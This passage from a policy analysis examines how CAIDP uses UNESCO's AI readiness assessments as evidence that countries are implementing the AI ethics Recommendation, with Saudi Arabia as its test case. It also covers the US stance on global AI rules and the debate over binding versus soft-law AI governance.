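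The administration does want influence abroad. Leadership in international AI diplomacy and security is one of the finished plan's three pillars, according to IAPP's *AI in every home*, and the White House issued an order on exporting American AI technology alongside the plan. The administration would rather have other countries build on American systems than negotiate shared rules with them. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States opposed global rules for AI, Common Dreams reported, while India's technology minister hoped more than 80 countries would endorse the summit declaration.

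This position has some force against UNESCO in particular. Governments that use AI to watch dissidents adopted the Recommendation as readily as democracies did, and Russia secured the clause that makes applying it voluntary. Rules that some governments ignore can put those that follow them at a disadvantage. The United States can also protect privacy and civil rights through its own laws, as its states have begun to do, without belonging to UNESCO.

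The complaint about burdens is weaker, because the Recommendation is not binding and so places none on companies. The United States also gives up its vote on UNESCO's future AI work by leaving, while China keeps its vote.

Hickok and Rotenberg answered that leadership in AI governance depends on credibility, which requires a willingness to accept constraints in the public interest. They argued that the drive for dominance was already pushing other countries to seek control over their own data, infrastructure and AI development. They accepted that the United States might win deals for data centres, chips and cloud services in the short term, but expected many countries to diversify their technology partnerships. They gave no figures for how many had begun.

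## Readiness assessments and the human-rights baseline, 2025 and 2026

While the United States was leaving UNESCO, dozens of other governments were working through the agency's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM). Their reports gave CAIDP a public record, which it had lacked in 2024, of individual governments' work with UNESCO on the Recommendation. CAIDP began to treat a completed assessment as progress in implementation. Saudi Arabia, which completed one in December 2024, is a hard test of whether completing an assessment shows such progress.

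### What governments answer

UNESCO launched the RAM in Prague on 13 December 2022. It starts with a few general questions. The first is whether the government plans to implement the Recommendation, through a national AI ethics commission or in some other way. Another is whether the government tells people when AI systems profile them or make decisions about them in public services. UNESCO sorts the other questions into five groups, which it calls dimensions.

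| Dimension | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Legal | National AI strategy, data protection, freedom of information, rules for buying AI, redress for harm |
| Social and cultural | Gender gap in internet use, trust in AI, environmental policy, minority languages |
| Scientific and educational | Research spending, publications on AI ethics, AI courses |
| Economic | Vacancies that require AI skills, company spending on AI services, high-tech exports |
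| Technical and infrastructural | Access to electricity, download speeds, data centres |

Many answers in UNESCO's readiness assessment are figures from public databases. Others describe laws and policies, and for most of these UNESCO also asks whether anyone has assessed how well they work. The assessment has no question about social scoring or mass surveillance, although the Recommendation opposes both by name. The closest questions are about data protection, including whether public bodies and companies have to meet different standards.

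An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with a national team. UNESCO wants that team to include ministries, academics, civil society, companies and UNESCO staff. They produce a country report on all five dimensions. UNESCO then draws up a roadmap with the government, suggesting which institutions to build or strengthen, so the government has a say in the advice it receives. The government can later ask for a new assessment to track its progress.

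UNESCO states that the aim of the readiness assessments is "not to rank countries against each other". CAIDP ranks countries, so it was using the results for a purpose UNESCO had ruled out.

UNESCO designed its *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), which covers a single AI system, mainly for officials who buy AI. A welfare ministry choosing software to screen benefit claims, for example, would describe the system and justify using AI at all, then go through the Recommendation's principles, recording safeguards and possible harms. UNESCO wants officials to start the assessment before the purchase, revisit it regularly once the system is in use, and preferably publish it.

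Before going on to the principles, officials completing this assessment have to establish that the system will not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. This directly checks compliance with the Recommendation's best-known sentence, but it works only if the agency is willing to fill in the form, and a security service that wants to watch the whole population has little reason to. UNESCO presents the assessment to the national team at the last RAM workshop, where the team discusses whether to adopt it. A country can therefore complete the RAM without checking any system for mass surveillance.

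### Counting assessments as implementation

The Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote in its press release for the 2025 CAIDP Index that many countries had "implemented" the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), "signaling progress on the UNESCO AI Ethics Recommendation". A month later, Yoder and Randolph went further, writing that countries in Latin America, the Middle East, Asia and Africa had made the most notable progress in implementing the Recommendation "by completing the Readiness Assessment Methodology". Neither statement is attributed to Hickok.

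Yoder and Randolph listed 15 countries that had completed the RAM by May 2025:

- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Brazil, Chile, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Mexico and Uruguay
- **Africa south of the Sahara:** Gabon, Kenya, Mozambique, Senegal and South Africa
- **Middle East and North Africa:** Morocco and Saudi Arabia
- **Asia:** Indonesia
- **Europe:** the Netherlands

More reports followed, including UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) in November. India's came out at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, after 18 months of work and consultations with more than 600 people and organisations, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*. The assessors found that India had about 16% of the world's AI talent but needed stronger legal frameworks and better coordination between national and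 regional authorities.

The reported number of countries varies with what people count. UNESCO (2025) told a UN commission on science and technology that the RAM was "currently being implemented in over 70 countries". CAIDP wrote in the 2026 edition of its index that UNESCO had helped more than 40 countries assess their readiness. The higher figure probably includes more assessments that were still under way.

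"Implemented" is a confusing word here because a country implements the RAM by answering questions, but implements the Recommendation by changing laws, institutions or practices. UNESCO calls the RAM a "diagnostic tool", and its findings are useful to governments but are largely lists of work still to do. In Chile, assessors found poor coordination between ministries on data and no policies on AI and the environment. In Kenya, they found internet connectivity of 17% in rural areas and 44% in urban ones.

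CAIDP can fairly say that completing an assessment shows more commitment than voting for the Recommendation in Paris, because the government has to give consultants access to its ministries and let UNESCO publish the results. The Recommendation provides for the RAM, so a government that takes part is carrying out one piece of it. The work can also lead to policy. UNESCO described Chile's report as the first stage of a larger initiative and included recommendations for updating the country's national AI policy. A "partly" rating for implementation seems reasonable in such a case, though an updated policy would be much better evidence than a recommendation to write one.

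Funding also affects which countries complete the RAM. UNESCO says the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has paid for assessments in 15 countries through three projects, and Japan for 24, mainly in Africa and small island states. The European Commission is supporting work in 18. Africa and Latin America are therefore well represented in CAIDP's list partly because donors funded assessments there, while a rich country with strict AI laws may never have applied for one.

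The McGovern Foundation is a donor to both CAIDP and this work. CAIDP also helped with UNESCO's course for civil servants through a network of experts that UNESCO set up partly to assist with readiness assessments. There is no sign that these ties changed any country's score.

CAIDP was more careful in the 2026 edition, writing that UNESCO developed the RAM "to assist Member States in implementing the Recommendation". But in his slides a few weeks after the edition came out, Rotenberg again described countries as implementing the Recommendation "through" the RAM. The slides are less reliable than the edition. They list one metric twice and date the African Union's AI strategy to 2025, while Yoder and Randolph give July 2024.

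### Saudi Arabia's assessment

The acknowledgements in UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2024) on Saudi Arabia begin with the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), the state body in charge of the kingdom's AI policy, and then thank UNESCO's headquarters for having "contributed to these efforts". A government would thank a partner this way, so the report looks less like an outside assessment. It also includes sections on the kingdom's international awards and its rankings in international indices.

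The report has five recommendations on law and regulation:

- AI standards for priority sectors
- regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision
- AI-specific terms in public procurement
- wider use of AI ethics assessments
- stronger rules on synthetic content

None of these headings mentions surveillance or the punishment of dissent. Wider ethics assessments could in principle cover surveillance systems, but only if the security agencies had to carry out those assessments.

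Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* gives the country 1 point out of 40 for political rights and 8 out of 60 for civil liberties. It describes a monarchy that relies partly on "pervasive surveillance" and the criminalisation of dissent to stay in power.

Both assessments could be accurate, because readiness for AI is different from protection of human rights. Data centres, trained engineers and well-organised government data make a country readier to use AI, including to watch its own people. Three of the RAM's five dimensions mostly measure this capacity. The legal dimension comes closer to measuring protection, but a data protection law is little help to someone the state can imprison for a social media post.

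CAIDP's other metrics partly address the problem. Freedom House gives Saudi Arabia 9 points out of 100 and classes it as "not free", so under the rule CAIDP has used since 2023, the country should get no credit for implementing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Giving it credit for implementing the Recommendation based on its RAM would be hard to reconcile with that result, because the Recommendation requires respect for the same rights. CAIDP could avoid this conflict by not giving a "yes" on the UNESCO question to any country that gets a "no" on the Universal Declaration.

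The Saudi government has used the assessment to improve its reputation. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia praised by UNESCO for achievements in artificial intelligence* (2024), relying on the state press agency, reported that UNESCO had called the kingdom's achievements a "global benchmark". When Saudi Arabia came third in another review of AI policy, the head of SDAIA cited UNESCO's praise again, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks third in global AI policy review, behind US, UK*.

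Also in December 2024, Saudi Arabia hosted the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh and called for a global agreement to govern AI with humanitarian and democratic values. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia calls for humanitarian AI after tightening screws on rights protesters* reported that activists were incredulous. They were campaigning to free people serving decades-long sentences for criticising the state on social media.

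Other Gulf governments have since completed the RAM. Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority announced in *UNESCO Launches Global Report on Bahrain’s AI Readiness* (2025) that UNESCO had highlighted the kingdom's "steady progress". In Oman, a ministry supervised the report's preparation, according to Black and White Oman's *UNESCO issues report on Oman’s readiness for artificial intelligence governance* (2026). A government that supervises its own assessment can influence its contents, even when an independent consultant does the work.

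Rotenberg's slides place many Middle Eastern countries in Tier IV, the second lowest, so none of this means CAIDP regards the Gulf states as models. The mistake is treating the RAM as evidence of implementation, which matters most to a reader who looks up only the UNESCO answer.

### Human rights as the foundation

Hickok has consistently based her case for regulating AI on human rights. She and Rotenberg wrote the lead article for the winter 2021/22 issue of Turkish Policy Quarterly, which was about AI and democratic values. Both sat on the journal's advisory board. The issue's editors wanted policies that promote "broad social inclusion", which they said relies on "fundamental rights, democratic institutions, and the rule of law". CAIDP describes its own mission in almost the same words.

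In April 2023, Hickok, speaking for herself, argued that AI could undermine human rights and that Congress must establish safeguards (University of Michigan School of Information, *Merve Hickok*, 2023).

CAIDP made the legal argument in more detail in a statement to the UN on 9 December 2022. It asked the UN to encourage countries to report on how AI affects the rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The statement covers 11 of the covenant's articles. Under the right to a fair trial, for example, CAIDP warned that police data full of errors and bias could lead AI systems to flag people as likely suspects. Under freedom of movement and freedom of association, it warned about remote biometric recognition, which lets the authorities identify and track people in public. This approach has an advantage over the Recommendation because countries that have ratified the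 covenant are already legally bound to respect these rights.

The fullest recent statement is *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, an article of 11 November 2026 by Hickok, Rotenberg and three colleagues about the choice of the next UN Secretary-General. They wrote that under António Guterres the UN had produced frameworks that "laid the foundation for human rights-based AI governance", and they put the Recommendation first among these. They described the RAM and the Ethical Impact Assessment as supplements that help governments evaluate their readiness and identify "critical institutional gaps". This describes the RAM better than Yoder and Randolph did in 2025.

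Hickok and her co-authors call the Recommendation a "foundation", which only needs others to build on it. Commentators might call it a human-rights "baseline", but a baseline is a minimum that every government has to meet, and nobody can hold a government to a minimum it applies voluntarily.

There is some evidence that others are doing so. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted without a vote Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights. Yuval Shany, the legal scholar who wrote the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, lists UNESCO's work among the sources cited in the preamble, alongside the two main human rights covenants. A preamble gives background and contains no requests to governments, so the citation only recognises the Recommendation. Shany welcomed the resolution but thought it fell short in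 several ways.

### Objections and CAIDP's answers

Rotenberg accepts the criticism that no one can enforce soft law such as the Recommendation. In his 2026 slides, he contrasted the binding AI Treaty with "soft-law frameworks such as the UNESCO Recommendation". He also said the treaty sets "minimum international standards", so if CAIDP has a baseline in the strict sense, it is the treaty.

The Council of Europe also opened the treaty to countries outside Europe, and CAIDP has campaigned for governments to join. CAIDP counted 41 signatories in April 2025, and Rotenberg counted 45 in May 2026. But a country is bound only when it ratifies, and CAIDP's writers have disagreed about whether the treaty has taken effect. Yoder and Randolph wrote in 2025 that it "went into force". A year later, Rotenberg was still asking whether enough countries would ratify it for that to happen. A government that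 wants to keep its surveillance systems can also decline to join.

Another objection is that the governments that adopted the Recommendation include some known for mass surveillance. CAIDP responds by calling for prohibitions on AI systems that undermine human rights and democratic values. Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, made a similar demand in September 2021, two months before UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation. She called for a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law, and a moratorium on the sale and use of those that pose serious risks until safeguards are in place.

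Prohibitions are harder to win than endorsements. Yoder and Randolph noted that South Korea's AI law of January 2025 places duties on high-impact systems but, unlike the EU's AI Act, doesn't prohibit uses of AI. Prohibitions also require courts that can restrain the police, so they would probably help least where surveillance is worst.

The most serious objection is that talk of ethics can replace legal rights. Tech Policy Press' *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism* warns that the Gulf states' non-binding AI strategies and guidelines risk "ethicswashing", in which a government uses ethical language to look responsible without limiting what it does. The article accepts that flexible rules can help innovation. The Recommendation is less open to this abuse than most ethics codes because it refers repeatedly to human rights law, but Saudi Arabia could still cite UNESCO's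 praise without giving its critics any more freedom.

CAIDP's own priorities suggest that it sees the limits of the Recommendation. In the 2023 edition of its index it told countries that they "must begin" implementing it. The seven policy recommendations in the 2025 press release don't name the Recommendation at all:

- worldwide backing for the AI Treaty
- bans on AI that weakens human rights or democratic values
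- human control of AI at every stage, including a duty to terminate systems
- implementation and enforcement of frameworks "such as the EU AI Act and the Hiroshima AI Process", the latter a G7 initiative
- algorithmic transparency, including the ability to contest adverse outcomes
- a UN special rapporteur for AI and human rights
- liability rules for AI systems

The Recommendation appears only in the list of developments, in the line about the RAM. CAIDP names two other frameworks to implement, though the words "such as" mean that the Recommendation could be included too. Implementation of the Recommendation remained one of CAIDP's 12 metrics, but CAIDP had put binding rules and new forms of oversight first.

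The special rapporteur would be an independent expert who investigates and reports on AI and human rights for the Human Rights Council. In a 2024 article that CAIDP quotes in its 2026 edition, Rotenberg argued that the post would bring "agility, authority, and competence" and complement existing efforts. A rapporteur could examine how a government uses AI even if that government had never joined the AI Treaty, and could question the flattering parts of a readiness report. The rapporteur could not order changes, however, and the Council's member governments would have to vote to create the post.
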